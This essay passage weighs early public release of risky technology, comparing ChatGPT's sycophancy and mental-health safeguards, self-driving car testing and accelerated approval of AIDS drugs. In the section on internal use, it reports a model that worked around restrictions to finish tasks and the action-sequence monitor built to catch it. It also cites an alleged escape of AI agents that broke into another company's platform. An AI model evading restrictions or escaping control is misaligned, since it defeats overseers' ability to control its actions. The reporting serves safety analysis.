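In its first account, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The five-day release could not reveal much about these changes either. Finding out whether a model makes people more dependent or isolated takes months of observation, and probably a comparison with similar people who use a different version.

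The public launch did give OpenAI a weekend of user reactions that nobody there could explain away. The company corrected the fault within days, far faster than most regulators could act, which is a reason to keep a model where its developer can change it. But volunteers in the alpha phase that OpenAI proposed afterwards might well have reacted the same way.

### Emotional reliance, suicide risk and the lawsuits

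When OpenAI withdrew the update, users went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which had weaknesses of its own. GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. OpenAI reported in *Helping people when they need it most* that GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. The company also acknowledged that its systems had sometimes failed in sensitive situations, and said it was strengthening safeguards, including in long conversations.

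On 2 September OpenAI set out a plan for the next 120 days. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), the company was starting to send some conversations showing acute distress to models that reason before they answer. It also planned stronger protections for teenagers, easier access to emergency services and a way for users to name trusted contacts.

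In late October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed signs of serious trouble. It also compared a new version of GPT-5 with older models on deliberately difficult conversations.

| Sign in conversations | Share of users in a week | Reduction in undesired responses from GPT-4o to new GPT-5, judged by clinicians | Automated score, earlier GPT-5 to new GPT-5 |
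|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

OpenAI said that August that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. With that many users, 0.15% would be about a million people a week and 0.07% about half a million. The groups overlap because one person can show several signs.

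The October figures do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many people think about suicide without ever using a chatbot, and some of those who raised it with ChatGPT may have received help. To estimate the harm, researchers would have to know how similar people fared without ChatGPT or with a safer version, and the figures do not include that comparison.

Rare cases are also difficult to detect. Among a million users, a rate of 0.15% means 1,500 people. A detector that found all of them but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would raise about 10,000 false alarms. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease and expects its estimates to change as its methods improve.

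The improvement looks real, though its size is uncertain. OpenAI used the same detailed guides to good and bad responses to train the model and to score it automatically, so one would expect those scores to rise steeply. The clinicians' judgments are better evidence and show a more modest gain over GPT-4o, although the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI estimated that undesired responses in live conversations fell by 65% to 80% compared with the mid-August version of GPT-5. Retraining can also change behaviour in other areas. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that most safety scores rose, but the score for handling extremist content fell from 0.933 to 0.925.

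OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. It had admitted in May that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process. By October, hundreds of millions of people had been using ChatGPT without a standard test for emotional reliance.

Families and users suing OpenAI petitioned California's courts in November 2025 to handle their cases together. The petition accompanies the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing or warnings. They also allege that its design fostered psychological dependence through stored personal details, human-like mannerisms, flattery and constant availability, and that people were injured or died as a result. Their complaint concerns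 the product's general design, not just the update that OpenAI withdrew after a few days.

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition for twelve cases and paused them until a coordinating judge took over. He found the cases complex and suitable for joint handling. He did not decide whether ChatGPT caused any death or injury.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI separately, joining Florida, which had sued in June. They mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, particularly to children (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They also accuse it of rushing from one model to the next with too little testing. By 1 December the coordinated proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against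 OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). That day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

OpenAI has acknowledged that the April update was sycophantic, that it released the update without testing specifically for sycophancy, and that its safeguards sometimes failed people in distress. The claims that its product caused particular deaths and that the company is legally responsible for them are allegations. How courts rule on these claims matters to the argument for early release, because an award could compensate some of the people already harmed.

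### Learning from use inside the company

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case in which the company learned from use without a public launch. The case involved a general-purpose model that can work by itself for very long periods and had recently disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave it to a limited group inside the company and monitored what it did. The model sometimes worked around restrictions to finish a task, in ways that the existing tests had not caught.

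The company then paused access. Staff turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs. They also built a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions and can stop the model and alert the user. A monitor that examines one action at a time can miss steps that seem harmless individually but together do something the user never allowed.

Before restoring access, OpenAI staff recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then reopened the model to limited internal use and, several weeks later, had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. Replaying a few incidents cannot rule out new kinds of failure, but OpenAI could keep watching the model while few people had access.

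OpenAI presents the episode as support for iterative deployment, and it does support part of the argument. Tests written in advance missed the failures, use revealed them, and tests based on the real incidents then made the model safer in use. But the users were employees of OpenAI, which stood to benefit and could withdraw the model without disrupting hundreds of millions of people. The case therefore weakens the claim that developers can learn only by exposing the public.

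An AI model can pose risks to people outside the company even if it is never released. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups allege that AI agents escaped from OpenAI's internal systems in July 2026 and broke into another company's online platform.

Internal use also reveals some harms better than others. Staff who give a model long technical tasks will notice if it oversteps its limits, but they are unlikely to discover how it affects a lonely fifteen-year-old who talks to it every night. Detecting that kind of harm requires users who resemble the people at risk, and enough of them for rare events to show up.

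Even so, a trial would need far fewer people than the whole public. Suppose that a new version raised the share of users showing signs of suicidal planning in a given week from 0.15% to 0.18%. By a standard statistical calculation, a trial would need about 290,000 people on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more people if the detector were imperfect, and it would have to run for months if the harm built up slowly. But 290,000 people are about one in 2,400 of ChatGPT's 700 million users. Researchers could tell them about the test, watch them more closely than the general public and stop the trial as soon as the results looked bad.

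## Self-driving cars on public roads

A company that tests a self-driving car in traffic exposes every pedestrian, cyclist and driver on the route to risk, whereas OpenAI can try out a new chatbot on volunteers. But outsiders can judge the results of the car tests more easily, because US companies must report these cars' crashes to the government and human drivers provide a standard of comparison.

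### RAND's argument against waiting

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND, compares letting the public use self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

Nobody knew how quickly people would adopt self-driving cars or how quickly the cars would improve, so the researchers ran 500 possible futures. The model, described in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), estimates road deaths with and without self-driving cars. It does not predict adoption or improvement. The user enters assumptions about adoption, traffic growth, the safety of ordinary cars, and how safe self-driving cars are at first and later.

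The 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter policies in nearly all futures in the short term and in every future in the long term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the gain at thousands of lives in 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands in 30. According to the study, though, even the short-term gain can reach hundreds of thousands.

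RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two possible futures. In the first, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, sales wait until 2040, when the cars are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

RAND argues that the cars' software improves with experience of varied roads and weather, so wide use speeds up improvement. In these two futures, however, the cars become nearly perfect in 2035 with early sales and by 2040 without them, a difference of only five years. Most of the extra lives saved probably come from starting to replace human drivers twenty years sooner.

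The earliest cars in the study were already safer than the average driver, so releasing them is not exploration, and the study does not support releasing cars that are worse than human drivers. In RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra suggested that cars "not quite as safe as human drivers" might save more lives overall if early use improved them quickly enough, but she gave no estimate. Such a release would have to pass a test like Gans's, which requires later gains to outweigh an expected loss at the start.

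The model's listed inputs do not include public reaction. Kalra warned that a backlash against a single crash, even by a relatively safe car, could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all. She thought the right standard was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and said this had not influenced the study.

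### Uber, Tesla, Cruise and Waymo

Uber tested its self-driving cars with a *safety driver*, an employee who sits at the wheel and takes over when the software fails. In 2018 one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona, the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. The safety driver was distracted. *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* (Millar and Heppner, 2023) reports that the software detected Herzberg but failed to classify her as a pedestrian and did not brake.

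The car was a Volvo with its own collision detection and emergency braking, which Uber had switched off to avoid erratic behaviour during tests. The chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, thought Volvo's system might have prevented the death. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. The company could have tested on a closed track, with a dummy, whether its software would brake for a person crossing the road.

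Tesla relies on paying customers to supervise its driver-assistance software. For years its owner's manuals have labelled many of the software's features "beta", meaning nearly finished but still in need of testing by real users. Customers give Tesla far more driving to learn from than a test fleet could, but they have no formal training in supervising the software. Millar and Heppner cite research in which inattention, such as looking away from the road, rose by a third among drivers using such systems, with some lapses lasting 45 seconds or more.

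By mid-2023, US data linked Tesla's systems to 736 crashes since 2019, including 17 deaths. Determining whether the software made driving more dangerous would also require the number of miles driven with it on and the crash rate of similar drivers on similar roads without it.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, operated driverless cars. In October 2023 in San Francisco, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged the person and probably made the injuries worse. Cruise's first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The dragging revealed a fault in how the car behaved after a collision, and regulators and other companies could not have learned from the crash if that detail had stayed secret.

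Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has expanded city by city. It opened a public taxi service in Phoenix in 2020, then added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, give the miles that its cars drove without a human driver:

| City | First year listed | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 74,000 (2020) | 20.9 million |
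| San Francisco | 70,000 (2022) | 13.5 million |
| Los Angeles | 140,000 (2023) | 5.0 million |

Waymo came closest of the four companies to taking the small, reversible steps that Popper and Lindblom recommended. It could stop after any step, and it kept its driverless cars off freeways throughout these years.

### Waymo's crash record

Two recent analyses compare Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. The Insurance Institute published the first, and Waymo produced the second.

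| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | 271.3 million, up to June 2026 |
| Human comparison | Drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways | Drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most |
| All crashes serious enough to report to police | 68% lower rate | Not used as a headline measure |
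| Crashes with any injury | 81% lower rate | 82% lower rate |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | No deaths in Waymo's crashes | 95% lower rate |

During the years studied, companies had to report even tiny scrapes involving self-driving cars, but people often don't tell the police about minor collisions. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 977 incidents involving several companies' cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 such crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance.

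Those judgements are subjective, and the mileage figures come from Waymo. The advantage also varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 3% higher, but this was based on only two crashes. Almost half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, which lowers the injury rate because fewer people could be hurt.

The Insurance Institute study is too small to tell us much about people outside the cars, because it includes only one Waymo crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. In Waymo's larger analysis, 7 crashes injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from human drivers, and 9 injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected. So the best evidence that people outside the cars benefit comes from Waymo itself, although the company publishes the data others would need to check the result.

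Neither analysis shows how Waymo's cars would perform elsewhere. Waymo's cities have little snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations because the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The results also do not cover other companies' cars, most of which cannot be assessed in this way because their makers publish few or no mileage figures.

In the Insurance Institute data, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. A drop is to be expected if the cars improved through deployment, but there were only 16 crashes in 2023, so the difference could also be due to chance.

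Neither of RAND's two scenarios has happened. By June 2026, Waymo's total driverless mileage was less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year, yet its cars were already far more than 10% safer than human drivers on the roads it chose. Kalra and Groves found that waiting would lead to few additional deaths only if cars improved rapidly without widespread use, which they considered implausible. Waymo's record suggests that this can happen, at least for taxis in selected cities.

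Slow expansion also limits how many deaths and serious injuries the cars can prevent. Waymo estimates that its cars have avoided about 55 crashes with serious injury or death, while more than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016 alone. Kalra's warning about a backlash was partly right. The Uber and Cruise crashes damaged public confidence and led to the closure of both companies' programmes, according to Teoh and colleagues, but other companies carried on.

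### School buses and the federal investigations

A known fault has also persisted in Waymo's cars. NHTSA found that they had driven past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses' red lights were flashing and their stop arms were out. Waymo said it had installed corrected software across its fleet by 17 November 2025, and it filed a recall that December.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall correction had worked. Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, reports that the regulator is investigating whether the cars still run those signs. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator acted because most of the reported incidents happened after the correction. Fleet growth may account for some of these later incidents. Waymo's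 recall filing reported no collisions.

The argument for early release assumes that finding a fault early leads to fixing it early. Waymo had a year to fix a widely known fault, its cars' failure to stop for school buses. It also did not need public roads to discover the fault, because stopping for a school bus is a written traffic rule, and engineers can test on a track whether cars follow it.

The National Transportation Safety Board opened a separate investigation in 2026 after a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone. The child had minor injuries.

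### How many miles a proof requires

Defenders of early release can argue that a company cannot prove its cars safe without putting them on the road in large numbers. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles such a proof would take, using the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

If a fleet has the same death rate as human drivers, 0.0000000109 per mile, its chance of covering *n* miles without a death is (1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% at 275 million miles, so a fleet that drives this far without a death has shown, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the human one. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

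This is a minimum, because one death would spoil the result even if the cars were much safer than people. A useful test should also give a safer fleet a good chance of passing. Kalra and Paddock set that chance at 80% and estimate the distance as

*n* = *a* × (2.487 / (*h* − *a*))²,

where *h* is the human death rate per mile and *a* is the fleet's. The formula is unreliable when the expected number of deaths is below about 30, so the first three rows below use exact probabilities instead. The last column assumes 4 million miles a week, roughly what Waymo reported when its total stood at 170 million.

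| True death rate compared with human drivers | Miles needed | Time for 100 test cars | Time at Waymo's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% lower | 435 million | 20 years | 2 years |
| 80% lower | 580 million | 26 years | 3 years |
| 50% lower | 1.8 billion | 81 years | 9 years |
| 20% lower | 11 billion | 518 years | 54 years |
| 10% lower | 51 billion | 2,300 years | 245 years |

The last row shows a serious problem with RAND's most permissive policy, which would admit cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers. A regulator could not tell from road deaths whether a car had met that standard, so it might admit some cars that were no safer than human drivers, or less safe. RAND acknowledged in 2017 that there was no accepted way to measure how safe these cars were.

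Waymo has only recently driven far enough for its number of deaths to be informative. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man, who was thrown against a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). If the test counts every death regardless of fault, that death raises the minimum distance from 275 million miles to 435 million.

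Counting serious injuries allows a comparison with human drivers much sooner than counting deaths alone. In Waymo's cities, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles. A fleet could therefore show a lower rate by driving about 14 million miles without such a crash, which would take Waymo less than a month. But injuries are then a surrogate endpoint for deaths, as tumour shrinkage is for survival. A car that is good at avoiding ordinary collisions could still have a rare fault that kills people.

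Kalra and Paddock's calculation also leaves out what engineers already know about a car. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher argues that it is more realistic to ask how much driving adds to developers' prior confidence. Suppose earlier tests leave a 10% probability that a car is twice as deadly as human drivers and a 90% probability that it is 80% safer than they are. After 100 million miles without a death, the probability that it is the more dangerous kind falls to about 1.5%. If that probability had started at 50%, it would still be about 12%. Better tests before release therefore reduce the amount of public driving needed, although the researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

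A company cannot prove a lower death rate without running its cars on public roads for a long time. But it can decide how strong the evidence must be before each expansion and how many people to expose at each stage.

### What simulation and safety drivers can replace

A simulator can make a child run out from behind a parked van thousands of times without endangering anyone. Test tracks do the same for fewer situations, with real brakes and sensors. Both methods suit dangers that engineers can name in advance, such as a pedestrian crossing the road or a stopped school bus. They are weaker at revealing dangers nobody thought to include, or how often a situation arises on real streets. In the Cruise crash, one vehicle threw a person under another, an unusual sequence that engineers might well not have simulated.

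Safety drivers let a company encounter such surprises with a person ready to step in. After each takeover, engineers can work out what the car would have done on its own, and so learn from a near miss much of what they would have learned from a collision. Google's cars covered about 1.3 million miles with safety drivers between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes. Two caused injuries and none caused deaths.

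A human supervisor provides protection only by paying attention, which is hard to do for hours while a car drives itself competently. Uber's safety driver failed to do this even though it was the job, and Tesla's customers have less preparation. Crash records from cars with safety drivers also reflect the combined performance of car and human, so the company eventually has to remove the driver to learn how the car performs alone.

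Kalra and Paddock expected uncertainty to remain even after simulation and supervised driving. They recommended pilot studies before widespread use, with developers, insurers, government and consumers sharing liability. They also wanted regulators to review the evidence at scheduled intervals and change the safety requirements accordingly. Waymo has expanded in stages that resemble a series of pilots, but the company largely chose those stages itself.

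### Rules for testing on the public

Millar and Heppner point out that even in the worst months of the COVID-19 pandemic, people would have thought it grossly irresponsible to release vaccines widely and test their safety afterwards. They ask why companies may test robots and AI on the public when these also pose significant risks to health. They propose borrowing three principles from medical research:

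- **Informed consent.** Developers should tell people that they are subjects of an experiment, explain its purpose and foreseeable risks, and give them a meaningful chance to opt out. The usual software licence is not enough.
- **Standard of care.** Subjects should keep the benefit of existing, proven safeguards while the developer tests something new.
- **Adverse event reporting.** Developers should report harms publicly, and testing could stop when harms exceed an agreed limit.

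The proposal is modest because it does not require randomised trials or heavy testing before release, and it leaves open whether the law or industry standards should enforce the principles.

The standard of care is the easiest requirement to apply to cars. It would have barred Uber from switching off Volvo's emergency braking without replacing it with something at least as good. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but no national rule makes them report mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates unless a company volunteers the figures. Teoh and colleagues want mandatory mileage reports by month and location. Companies can ask passengers and Tesla's customers for consent, but they cannot ask every pedestrian on a street.

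Defenders of road testing reply that pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either. Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, noted in 2016 that 35,200 people had died on US roads the year before and asked how many more would die while society waited for perfect cars. If Waymo's figures are right, banning its cars would put pedestrians in more danger.

This reply is a good one when there is strong evidence that the car injures fewer people outside it. Uber had no such evidence in 2018, and its test car had lost a safeguard that the ordinary Volvo had. The reply also relies on a comparison with the average human driver, and that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Medical research normally compares a new treatment with the best proven one. The equivalent on the road would be closer to an alert driver in a recent car with automatic braking. Teoh and colleagues regard both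 comparisons as legitimate.

Pedestrians' total risk also depends on how much the cars drive. Robotaxis travel many miles empty, and they may attract passengers who would otherwise walk or take a bus. But their crash rate is 68% lower than human drivers', so they would have to drive more than three times the miles they replaced before the number of crashes rose.

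## AIDS drugs and the origin of accelerated approval

People with AIDS in the late 1980s demonstrated for the right to take drugs that nobody had shown to work, whereas pedestrians never asked to share the road with test cars. Their campaign led the FDA to release one such drug to thousands of patients in 1989 and contributed to the accelerated approval rule of 1992. By 1994, some of the same activists were asking the agency to slow down.

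### The campaign for access

AZT was the first drug against HIV, the virus that causes AIDS. *Expanding Access to Investigational Therapies for HIV Infection and AIDS* (Nichols, 1991) describes the trial that got it approved. Nineteen of the 137 patients on a placebo died, compared with one of the 145 on AZT. An independent board stopped the trial in September 1986, and the FDA approved AZT the following March without the usual third phase of testing. Two years later, another trial showed that half the recommended dose worked as well, so the rushed approval had exposed some patients to side effects they could have avoided.

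Many patients could not tolerate AZT or got worse despite taking it, and they had no other approved drug against the virus. In October 1988 the protest group ACT UP (AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power) demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters. According to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters* (2025), the protesters had a handbook of more than forty pages explaining drug law and approval procedures. They said they still wanted drugs to be safe and effective and were only asking the FDA to act "quicker".

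AIDS activists also wanted to change the trials. ACT UP/New York's *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* (1989) called placebo trials "a medically-sanctioned form of Russian roulette". Its practical objection was that desperate participants took other drugs on the side, which obscured the results. The group demanded voting seats for people with AIDS on every committee that chose drugs or designed trials.

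In 1987 the FDA created a formal procedure for giving unapproved drugs to desperately ill patients, but activists complained that it required almost as much evidence as approval did. Jim Eigo of ACT UP proposed a "parallel track" for patients who could not join a trial and had no reasonable alternative. They would be able to take a drug once it had passed its first safety tests, while the trials continued.

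Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's main institute for AIDS research, at first feared that wider access would compete with the trials. Levi (1991), in *Unproven AIDS Therapies*, reports that activists persuaded him it would not if only people unable to join a trial were eligible. Trials might improve, since patients who had enrolled only to get a drug often broke the rules. Staley (2026), in *"Annus Horribilis" and The War on Science*, recalls that an activist took Fauci to meet a patient who had to choose between AZT and a drug that could prevent blindness. Fauci endorsed the parallel track the next day, in June 1989.

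### Didanosine before approval

The first candidate was didanosine, or ddI, made by Bristol-Myers. That July the company, government officials, activists and community doctors met in New York and agreed to offer it to people with "no other options". The programme began in September and included three trials for 2,600 patients. People who could not join a trial could get ddI free if they could not tolerate AZT or were getting worse on it. Officials announcing the release warned of painful nerve damage and injury to the pancreas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Widespread Use of Experimental AIDS Drug Approved*.

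More than 21,000 people received ddI in this way between 1989 and 1991, according to the FDA's *Expanded Access and Expedited Approval of New Therapies Related to HIV/AIDS*. Activists' figures range from 16,000 to 35,000.

Although the release was large, doctors learned little from it about whether ddI worked. In March 1990 newspapers reported that patients in the access programme were dying at a much higher rate than those in the trials. The FDA, the company and patient advocates replied that the patients in the access programme had been sicker from the start. That was plausible, but without a randomly chosen comparison group nobody could separate the effect of the drug from the effect of the illness.

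Meanwhile the trials filled slowly. According to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, Thomas Merigan of Stanford University said that the programme had probably delayed the licensing of ddI and a related drug, ddC, and that trials should fill up before wider access begins. Bristol-Myers answered that its records showed free ddI going only to people who could not join a trial. Activists blamed the slow enrolment on older recruitment problems. Levi points out that nobody had set up an independent evaluation that could settle the matter. The company also gained a chance to teach most of the country's AIDS doctors about its product before approval, which the law normally forbids.

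A later programme, for another drug called d4T, was better designed because it gave patients the drug while also helping doctors learn how to use it. Bristol-Myers gave each patient one of two doses and found that the lower dose was safer, according to *Access Versus Answers* (Harrington, 1996).

### The bargain of 1992

The FDA approved ddI in October 1991, based largely on *CD4 counts*. CD4 cells are immune cells that HIV destroys, and the number in a patient's blood falls as the disease advances. A healthy person has more than 800 per cubic millimetre. After eight weeks, patients who had switched from AZT to ddI had gained about fifteen per cubic millimetre, while those who stayed on AZT continued to lose them. The agency approved ddC for use with AZT in June 1992, also based on CD4 counts.

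That December the FDA made this approach a general procedure. *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992) lets a company sell a drug based on a surrogate endpoint, with a confirmatory trial to follow. The drug must treat a serious or life-threatening disease and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatment. The FDA expected that the trial would usually be under way at the time of approval. If the trial fails, or the company does not pursue it diligently, the agency can withdraw the drug through a faster procedure than usual.

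Some critics thought this lowered the legal standard. Paul Leber, who headed the FDA's division for neurological drugs, objected that a "promising" drug is not the same as one known to be safe and effective, according to Pharma Intelligence's *FDA Accelerated Approval Reg Is Inconsistent With FD&C Act*. The agency replied that the law requires proof that a drug has the effect its maker claims, and that an effect on a surrogate can count if it is important enough to outweigh the risks.

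The FDA conceded that surrogates had misled doctors before. Certain heart drugs suppressed irregular beats, as intended, but increased deaths. A surrogate can fail because it has no causal role in the disease, or because the drug does some other harm that cancels out its benefit. The agency still predicted that the rule would not put large numbers of ineffective drugs on the market, partly because companies would have to resolve any doubts by completing their studies.

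### Testing CD4 counts and viral load

People with fewer CD4 cells are generally sicker, but the count is a good surrogate only if patients also fare better when a drug raises it. Testing this requires trials that measure both the count and the patients' health. When the FDA approved ddI, its evidence for such a link came from trials of AZT.

The first result was encouraging. In 1992 the trial behind ddI's approval confirmed that switching from AZT to ddI helped patients, though only modestly.

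*Concorde* (Concorde Coordinating Committee, 1994) compared starting AZT immediately with waiting for symptoms in 1,749 infected people who still felt well. Immediate treatment produced clearly higher CD4 counts, but after three years 18% of each group had developed AIDS or died. Anyone judging by the counts alone would have concluded that early AZT was working. In another trial, described in Treatment Action Group's *Vexed Virologists*, the average CD4 count rose by 8.6 in one group and fell by 5.9 in the other. After a year, 65% of the first group were alive, compared with 71% of the second.

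So the CD4 count led to the right conclusion about switching sick patients to ddI but the wrong one about giving AZT to people without symptoms. A surrogate that predicts benefit for one drug at one stage of a disease may not do so for another drug or stage. The FDA had described a similar problem in its 1992 rule, noting that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes more reliably than heart disease.

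*Viral load*, the amount of HIV in the blood, is closer to the cause of the illness. It became important with the protease inhibitors, a new class of drugs that attack a different part of the virus. Many patients who took them with older drugs had 99% less virus in their blood. In a trial reported in 1996, adding the protease inhibitor ritonavir to older drugs halved the risk of death over six months. Large falls in viral load therefore accompanied longer survival, as expected of a good surrogate, although one successful drug could not prove the link. The FDA later accepted lasting suppression of the virus as grounds for traditional approval.

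### How the early drugs turned out

| Drug | Approved | Main evidence at approval | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ddI | October 1991 | Small rise in CD4 counts | Modest benefit confirmed in 1992; rare but fatal inflammation of the pancreas |
| ddC | June 1992 | CD4 counts in a small trial with AZT | Promised studies not done; a 1993 trial found no advantage over AZT alone in patients who had already taken AZT |
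| d4T | June 1994 | Surrogate endpoints | Confirmatory trial too small to show whether it was better than AZT; traditional approval in 1995 |
| Saquinavir | December 1995 | CD4 counts and viral load | Longer survival in advanced patients, reported in May 1996 |
| Ritonavir | March 1996 | Deaths halved over six months | Traditional approval from the start |
| Indinavir | March 1996 | Surrogate endpoints | Large public trial, planned for 2,000 patients |

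The failure over ddC changed activists' minds more than anything else. According to an account published by Treatment Action Group, one activist on the FDA's advisory panel saw no evidence that the drug was safe and effective but voted to approve it because patients had so little else. Its maker, Hoffmann-La Roche, then sold the drug without running the studies it had promised.

Accelerated approval contributed to combination therapy, which from 1996 turned AIDS from an almost always fatal disease into a chronic one for many patients. Saquinavir and indinavir both reached the market this way, and doctors combined them with older drugs such as ddI. But saquinavir went on sale only five months before Roche reported that it prolonged survival, and ritonavir did not need accelerated approval. Most of the improvement came from a much better class of drugs. Doctors also learned more about ddI's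 dangers as patients took it for years, and it is no longer a first-choice treatment.

### The activists divide

In June 1994 Treatment Action Group, which Staley had co-founded, and three other organisations asked the FDA not to invite an early application for saquinavir. Treatment Action Group's *Letter to David Kessler, US FDA* (1994) argued that approval on weak evidence would also spoil later research. Researchers would feel obliged to compare each new protease inhibitor with saquinavir, and if nobody knew whether saquinavir worked, matching it would not show that the new drug did.

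The group instead proposed a very large, simple trial of about 18,000 participants. Each would take saquinavir or a placebo along with whatever other HIV drugs they chose, while the sickest patients would get saquinavir outright.

Many activists were furious. POZ's *TAG, ACT UP in Hot Fax War* reports that Martin Delaney, founder of the patient group Project Inform, wanted protease inhibitors approved as quickly as possible, even if nobody really knew how effective they were. Jeff Getty of ACT UP/Golden Gate said he had expected to have one in his medicine cabinet by November.

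Staley defended the proposal in POZ, a magazine for people with HIV. He wrote that earlier trials had been large enough to detect only dramatic benefits. A standard calculation supports him. If 20% of patients would die during a trial without the drug, researchers need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that halves deaths, and about 1,450 in each group for one that cuts deaths by a fifth. Far more people than that took ddI outside the trials.

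Staley also asked who had benefited from early access. He had a specialist doctor, read the treatment newsletters and could make informed guesses about new drugs. Patients in public clinics usually got AZT until they could no longer tolerate it or died, because most doctors would not bother with drugs of unproven benefit. Reliable evidence would help those patients too.

Delaney's side had a point, since saquinavir prolonged some lives and other people probably died waiting for it. But the letter may not have caused much of the delay, because the FDA had already told Roche that its application was premature. The campaign also improved the evidence. Roche doubled one of its trials to 3,000 patients, and ritonavir's maker used a design from Treatment Action Group for the trial that showed fewer deaths among patients taking the drug. Gregg Gonsalves, who signed the letter, still defends large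 access programmes before approval. But in The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*, he argues that the FDA should withhold approval until companies produce the evidence, because they have little other reason to finish their studies.

### What made the exposure defensible

AIDS patients were dying and could die before better evidence arrived, so a drug might be worth taking even if it had a poor chance of helping them. By contrast, someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters loses little if a new version arrives six months later.

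**The patients had no good alternative.** The ddI programme checked this for each patient and excluded anyone doing well on AZT. Most AI users do have an alternative, the version they already use, as OpenAI showed when it restored GPT-4o within about a day of withdrawing it. People who cannot reach a doctor may have a stronger claim to an unproven medical chatbot, but that would justify offering it only to them, as the parallel track offered unproven drugs only to patients without a good alternative.

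AIDS activists knowingly asked for risk when they campaigned for access to unproven drugs. People sign up for a chatbot to get a useful product, and few have asked to try changes whose effects the company does not yet know.

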